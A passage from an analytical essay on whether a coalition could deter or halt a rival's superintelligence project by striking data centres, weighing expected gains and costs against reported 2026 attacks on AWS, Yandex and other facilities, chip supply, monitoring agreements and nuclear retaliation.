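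The distinction was soon lost in *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The entry attributes the suggestion of strikes to the report itself and says the recommendation was widely criticised as reckless, without naming any critics. A Chinese official who saw only this entry would think that a prominent American institute wanted to bomb China's data centres. The report had noted that prospects for talks were improving, after the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

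Planning could still make a mistaken attack less likely if it forced officials to decide in advance how much evidence they would need. In the earlier example with s = 0.5 and L = 100, a government that expected to lose 20 by attacking would have to be at least 40 per cent sure that the project was real and dangerous. Against a nuclear power, it might expect to lose 45 and would have to be at least 90 per cent sure. If it expected to lose more than 50, it could not justify the strike even if it were certain about the project.

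## Whether an attack on an AI project would work

Most of the examples so far assume that an attack has an even chance of stopping the project. For an AI project, the actual chance depends on whether the coalition can find the project, judge how close it is to finishing, interrupt the work and keep it interrupted. The coalition must also be able to withstand the rival's retaliation, which affects K rather than s.

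Governments at war attacked at least ten data centres in 2026, which provides some evidence about whether an attack on an AI project would work. As far as anyone has reported, none of these governments was trying to prevent a superintelligence.

### The attacks of 2026

In early March, days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud computing company. A strike near a third AWS facility, in Bahrain, damaged it too, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The attacks forced all three offline and interrupted banking and payments (Kahn, 2026). They caused structural damage and power failures, and the water used to fight fires did further damage.

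Repairs went slowly. At the end of April, AWS expected the UAE work to take several more months, and its status page still listed 37 services there as disrupted (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). Bahrain had gone completely offline after a second group of data centres failed that month. In September, AWS gave up on recovering anything stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). It was still working on the other two.

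The strikes harmed AWS's customers much less than its buildings. Most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, according to an AWS statement quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

Ukraine's attacks on Russia in October came closer to hitting an AI project. Between 8 and 11 October, its drones struck three of the six data centres of Yandex, a Russian internet company that trains its own language models. Two of Yandex's three supercomputers were at the first site. Ukraine then hit an AI centre belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and a data centre serving the social network VKontakte. Yandex had rehearsed losing one data centre but not three in four days, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026).

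After a month, Yandex had restored 97.16 per cent of its cloud customers' data. It could not recover the rest, but customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reports that by early December Yandex had restored access to 99.99 per cent of the files in its consumer storage service. Experts expected that replacing the damaged equipment would take about six months.

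Accounts of the damage to the three supercomputers conflict. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reported that all three had probably suffered serious damage and that replacing their chips could take years. Eleven days later, Yandex, which had a reason to play down the damage, said that all three were unharmed, that it had moved them to safer places, and that they would train language models again once they were back online (The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026)). A coalition that attacked a rival's project might likewise not know, weeks later, whether it had delayed the project by years or by only a few weeks.

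Other attacks received less coverage. NDTV reported that a missile hit a data centre of Iran's Bank Sepah in March. Iranian state media said an American-Israeli strike in April damaged a data centre at Sharif University in Tehran that supports Iran's AI platform (The New Arab, *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system*, 2026). On 19 October, a Russian missile destroyed a Ukrainian telecommunications company's data centre, which the owner says it cannot restore (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center*, 2026).

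In the Gulf and in Russia, data was restored within weeks or months if a copy existed elsewhere, while buildings and machines took much longer to restore or were never restored. An AI project's most valuable data are its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are easy to copy. Its computing power is much harder to replace. AWS's customers could move their work because AWS had machines in other regions, but a rival already using every advanced chip it could obtain would have no spare ones to move its work to.

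### Finding the project

Training the most capable models takes so much computing power and electricity that a large project is hard to hide. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* points out that most data centres stand above ground and cannot move. The Stargate campus in the UAE, which Iran has threatened, was originally planned to cover ten square miles.

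But an attacker can't tell from the outside of a building what its computers are doing. The same data centre can process payments and train a language model, and two of the three Yandex sites did both kinds of work. A rival can also hide its data centres after an attack. Yandex responded to the attacks by opening data centres at secret locations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*.

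If the rival spreads the work over many sites, the coalition is less likely to find them all, but it may not need to. If it has a 90 per cent chance of finding each of ten equal sites, it has only a 35 per cent chance of finding all ten. On average, however, it finds nine, which hold nine tenths of the rival's chips.

The rival could agree to let others monitor its computers. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep records that they could not secretly alter. A joint body would compare these records with inventories of chips and request access where something looked wrong. Chips might eventually provide cryptographic proof of how their owners had used them without revealing details of the training.

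This kind of monitoring could expose a hidden project, but it could also show the coalition where to attack. Daley draws on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access needed to check compliance also reveals weaknesses an enemy could exploit. Better AI analysis lets inspectors detect more cheating and infer more secrets from the same records. Limiting what they see protects the secrets but leaves more doubt about compliance.

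Daley also expects a state to refuse monitoring if it thinks a lead in AI would be lasting and decisive, because monitoring would warn others and so weaken its advantage. The coalition is therefore least likely to be able to inspect the projects that would alarm it most.

### Judging how far it has got

A coalition with complete records of the rival's computing would still know more about how much work had been done than about how capable the resulting models were. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by a single author who does not speak for the institute, argues that even developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding flaws in software. A finished model can also become considerably more capable through further training or better tools. A foreign government has to estimate all this from outside, partly by interpreting what its spies hear from the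 developers.

Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular if a state threatens to attack once a project crosses a line that nobody can detect without inspections. To avoid the circularity, the state would have to threaten targets it could already identify, such as ordinary data centres or sites unrelated to AI.

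The coalition could avoid having to judge progress by attacking any project with more than a certain amount of computing power. The essay favours limits of this sort, set on the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. They are easier to monitor and leave more time to respond. But they would also catch harmless projects and delay some of the benefits of AI. If only one large data centre in five is part of a dangerous project, a coalition that knows nothing else about them has a π of 0.2, which is too low to justify an attack in most of the earlier examples.

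### Interrupting the work

The strikes of 2026 leave little doubt that an attacker with drones or missiles can put a data centre out of action. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes this weakness to data centres' size, fixed locations and interdependent systems. The Associated Press calls them softer targets than oil refineries. Russian air defences near the Yandex sites did not prevent the attacks, and one analyst told the agency that Russia did not have enough of them to cover such a large country.

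Damaging some sites is easier than stopping a project. MIRI points out that even Stuxnet affected only a small share of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips may vary in design and belong to several organisations, so one piece of malware is unlikely to reach them all before somebody notices and turns off the power. Tampering with a training run may achieve little, since developers watch a model's performance closely and can return to a copy saved before the tampering. Missiles and drones would also have to hit enough of the hardware, and a government might hesitate to use them openly.

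In two tabletop exercises described in the essay, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects in secret, but both kept making progress, though more slowly. According to the essay, espionage, cyberattacks and even military strikes have not halted AI development in any game observed so far, but the sample is limited. The result also depends on what the organisers assumed about each kind of attack. Because a smaller project could lose everything in one night, the games are best used as evidence about rivalries between two large countries.

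Defences will probably improve. The UAE is considering putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, and is reportedly reviewing its plans for the Stargate campus. Developers can also spread training over several locations, though moving data between them slows and complicates the work. These measures take time and money, so a rival in a hurry may prefer one large, exposed site.

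### Making the interruption last

In this example, the rival needs six more months at full speed to finish. An attack destroys some of its chips, but the rival has a recent copy of the model and continues with the remaining chips. The table shows how the resulting delay, in months, depends on replacement chips.

| Share of chips lost | Replaced all at once after six months | Replaced all at once after three years |
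|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 3 | 6 |
| 90% | 5.4 | 32 |

With K = 20 and L = 100, the coalition needs to gain a little over two years, according to the earlier calculation of what a delay is worth. Only the bottom right case meets that requirement, and only if the attack has at least about an 81 per cent chance of causing the delay. Destroying nine tenths of the chips is not enough if the rival can buy new ones within six months.

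A coalition that controls the supply of advanced chips could therefore do much more lasting damage than one that does not. Russia offers a partial example. Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, which the Council on Foreign Relations says Russia cannot easily replace. If Yandex is right that the supercomputers survived, the shortage did not matter this time. A single important supplier could also still break the embargo.

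Published research shortens the delay. If other developers keep finding better methods, so that the computing power needed for a given result halves every year, the delay in the bottom right case falls from 32 months to about 21, and the attack is no longer worthwhile. The rival's own staff still know how the project works, and they can contribute to this progress while they wait for new machines.

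An attack could also fail because the model's weights have been copied. If the rival has finished training the system, a copy could still run on other computers, perhaps in another country, after the data centre is destroyed. The attack would then come too late, much as attacks on Iran came too late to destroy the uranium it had already enriched. A copy of a partly trained model would be less useful, since someone would still have to supply the chips to finish training it.

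Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet activist, thinks Ukraine's attacks put Russia "far behind in the AI race". The Council on Foreign Relations expects them to have almost no effect on the global race, because Russia was already years behind. Both may be right, because an attack can badly damage one country's AI industry without changing when the first superintelligence arrives. A coalition worried about superintelligence itself would therefore have to deal with the leading projects, which are harder to stop.

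### MIRI's conditions for deterrence

An attack that only causes a delay may be worth carrying out and still be a poor threat. The MIRI essay lists seven conditions that a threat has to meet:

1. The builder cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
2. Other states can monitor the line.
3. They can communicate it clearly.
4. The builder believes they are able to carry out the threat.
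5. The builder believes they are willing to.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the builder would gain.
7. The builder responds to costs and benefits.

The essay concludes that MAIM falls short on several of these, chiefly because of its red lines. Doubts about monitoring and about the attacker's ability also apply to an actual attack. The harm to the builder matters only for deterrence, and the prospect of a delay is an especially weak deterrent. With an annual discount factor of δ = 0.9, a finished project worth 100 to the rival today is worth 95 if it arrives six months late and 73 if three years late. A rival that expects to spend 40 on the project will build it in either case.

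To deter such a rival, the coalition would have to threaten to punish it as well as delay its project, for example by attacking targets unrelated to AI. According to the essay, this is more dangerous than threatening the project alone. In its account, cautious leaders might still give up a risky project even when the expected gain is positive, because they would dread losing a huge investment or starting a war. But leaders who fear that a rival will reach superintelligence first may accept risks they would normally refuse.

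The essay applies these conditions to the United States and China threatening each other. A coalition facing a small state would meet more of the conditions. The small state would have good reason to believe that the coalition could destroy its data centres, and an embargo could make the delay long enough to matter.

### The reply

Nuclear weapons change what happens after an attack on a data centre, but they don't hide or strengthen the data centre itself. Suppose stopping a small state's project is worth L = 100 to the coalition, and that s = 0.5 and K = 20, so an attack gains the coalition 30 on average. If the state had nuclear weapons and one attack in ten would lead it to use them, at a loss of 500 to the coalition, K would rise by 50 to 70. With s still at 0.5, the attack would lose the coalition 20 on average.

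Nuclear weapons may lower s indirectly, because a coalition afraid of nuclear war might limit itself to deniable sabotage, which is less likely to stop the project than an open strike. Large nuclear powers also tend to have many data centres and strong air defences, which also lower s. But those advantages come from size and wealth, so a large country without nuclear weapons could have them too.

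A rival without nuclear weapons can still retaliate against data centres. Ukraine attacked Russian data centres shortly after Russia had attacked Ukrainian ones, and Russia destroyed another in Ukraine the following week. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed. The coalition in this story owns most of the world's computing power, so it has more to lose than the rival from such a war. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend for American AI infrastructure would reduce those losses. It would also lower K, which could make attacking more attractive to the United States.

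Some writers think AI could remove the protection that nuclear weapons give. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that AI could speed up military research and lower costs enough for a country to field systems that find an enemy's hidden nuclear forces and intercept the missiles that survive a first strike. He thinks only the United States and China could plausibly attempt such a strike.

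The argument depends on a long chain of assumptions. Pimpale sets his scenario in the mid-2030s and estimates that a country would need two to five years to prepare such a strike after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. He assesses whether the strike is technically possible, not whether any government would order it. AI already does much of the programming he expects it to do by then, so his date may prove too late, but the satellites and interceptors would still have to be built and launched. In the meantime, the rival could enlarge its arsenal, keep more of its forces on alert or seek a treaty. Pimpale thinks the leading country could respond to these countermeasures faster than the rival could adopt them, but Fearon expects the countermeasures to keep up.

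A defence also has to be extremely reliable. If 20 warheads survive the first strike and the defence has a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, the chance of stopping all 20 is 36 per cent.

This possibility mainly gives the coalition a reason to fear the finished project, because L is larger if the rival's system could one day disarm the coalition's nuclear members. K would fall only if the coalition had such a system itself. A coalition deciding whether to attack now faces the nuclear weapons its rival already has.

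### Three rivals

A small state without nuclear weapons probably has few suitable sites and has to import its chips. The coalition could disable those sites and then block replacements. But the computers may belong to a foreign company, as they did in the UAE and Bahrain, so an attack would also harm the owner and its other customers. If the company is based in a coalition country, that country's government may be able to order it to cut off the project instead. A small state with a powerful ally could keep copies of its work there. Ukraine stores critical data in allied European countries, which has limited the harm from Russian attacks, while Russia has made itself more vulnerable by insisting on keeping all its data at home.

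A secret group inside a coalition member might be a company or a government department. The police could seize its computers, so the coalition would hardly need to bomb it. Finding it would be the main difficulty, since a few thousand chips could be lost among the millions doing ordinary work. The records in Daley's proposed agreement would help most here, because national law would require companies to keep them and inspectors could look for chips whose owners could not account for their use. If the member's own government were protecting the group, that government's records would be much less trustworthy, and the coalition would have to confront an ally.

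A large nuclear power would have trouble hiding its biggest data centres, but it has many of them, can rebuild on its own territory and may make its own chips. Even if the coalition could interrupt the work, it might not dare to.

The table gives each part a probability, assuming the earlier parts have gone well. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Small state | Secret group | Nuclear power |
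|---|---|---|---|
| The coalition finds the project | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| It judges the danger in time | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| It interrupts the work | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The interruption lasts | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| The coalition can bear the reply | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **All five** | **28%** | **14%** | **2%** |
| **Interrupts and lasts only (s)** | **56%** | **63%** | **15%** |

Each step against the small state is likely to succeed, but the chance that all five succeed is only 28 per cent. If each step had a 70 per cent chance, the overall chance would be 17 per cent. People who judge a plan by how plausible each step sounds are therefore likely to be too confident in it.

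### Where the multiplication misleads

The total for all five steps, 14 per cent, is the chance that they will all succeed, judged before the coalition has found anything. Once the coalition has found the secret group and understood what it is doing, the first two steps are done, and s, the chance of stopping the project, is 63 per cent. With L = 100 and K = 20, an attack would gain 43. A coalition that used 14 per cent for s would wrongly hold back, because that is below the break-even figure of 20 per cent.

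Multiplying average probabilities can also understate an attack's overall chance of success when the same thing makes several steps easier. A single huge data centre, for example, is easy to find, easy to interrupt and slow to replace. Suppose half of all projects are like this, and an attack on them has a 90 per cent chance of success at each of the five steps. The other half are scattered and hidden, and the chance at each step is 50 per cent. The average for each step is 70 per cent, and multiplying the five averages gives 17 per cent. But the chance that all five steps succeed is 59 per cent for the first kind of project and 3 per cent for the second, which makes 31 per cent overall.

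The number of steps is partly the analyst's choice. An analyst who split each of the five into two and gave each half a 70 per cent chance would get a total of 3 per cent without learning anything new about the project. Some steps may also be unnecessary. If the coalition attacks every large project without judging its progress, the figure for the small state rises from 28 to 40 per cent, though more of the attacks will be on harmless projects. And if a first attempt to interrupt the nuclear power's work fails, a second with the same independent chance of success would raise the chance of completing that step from 50 to 75 per cent, provided the rival had not used the time between attempts to protect itself.

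Other steps are missing from the list. The coalition's members have to agree to act, or one of them has to act alone. The rival must also not have a second project that the coalition doesn't know about. If both conditions had an 80 per cent chance of being met, the small state's 28 per cent would fall to 18 per cent.
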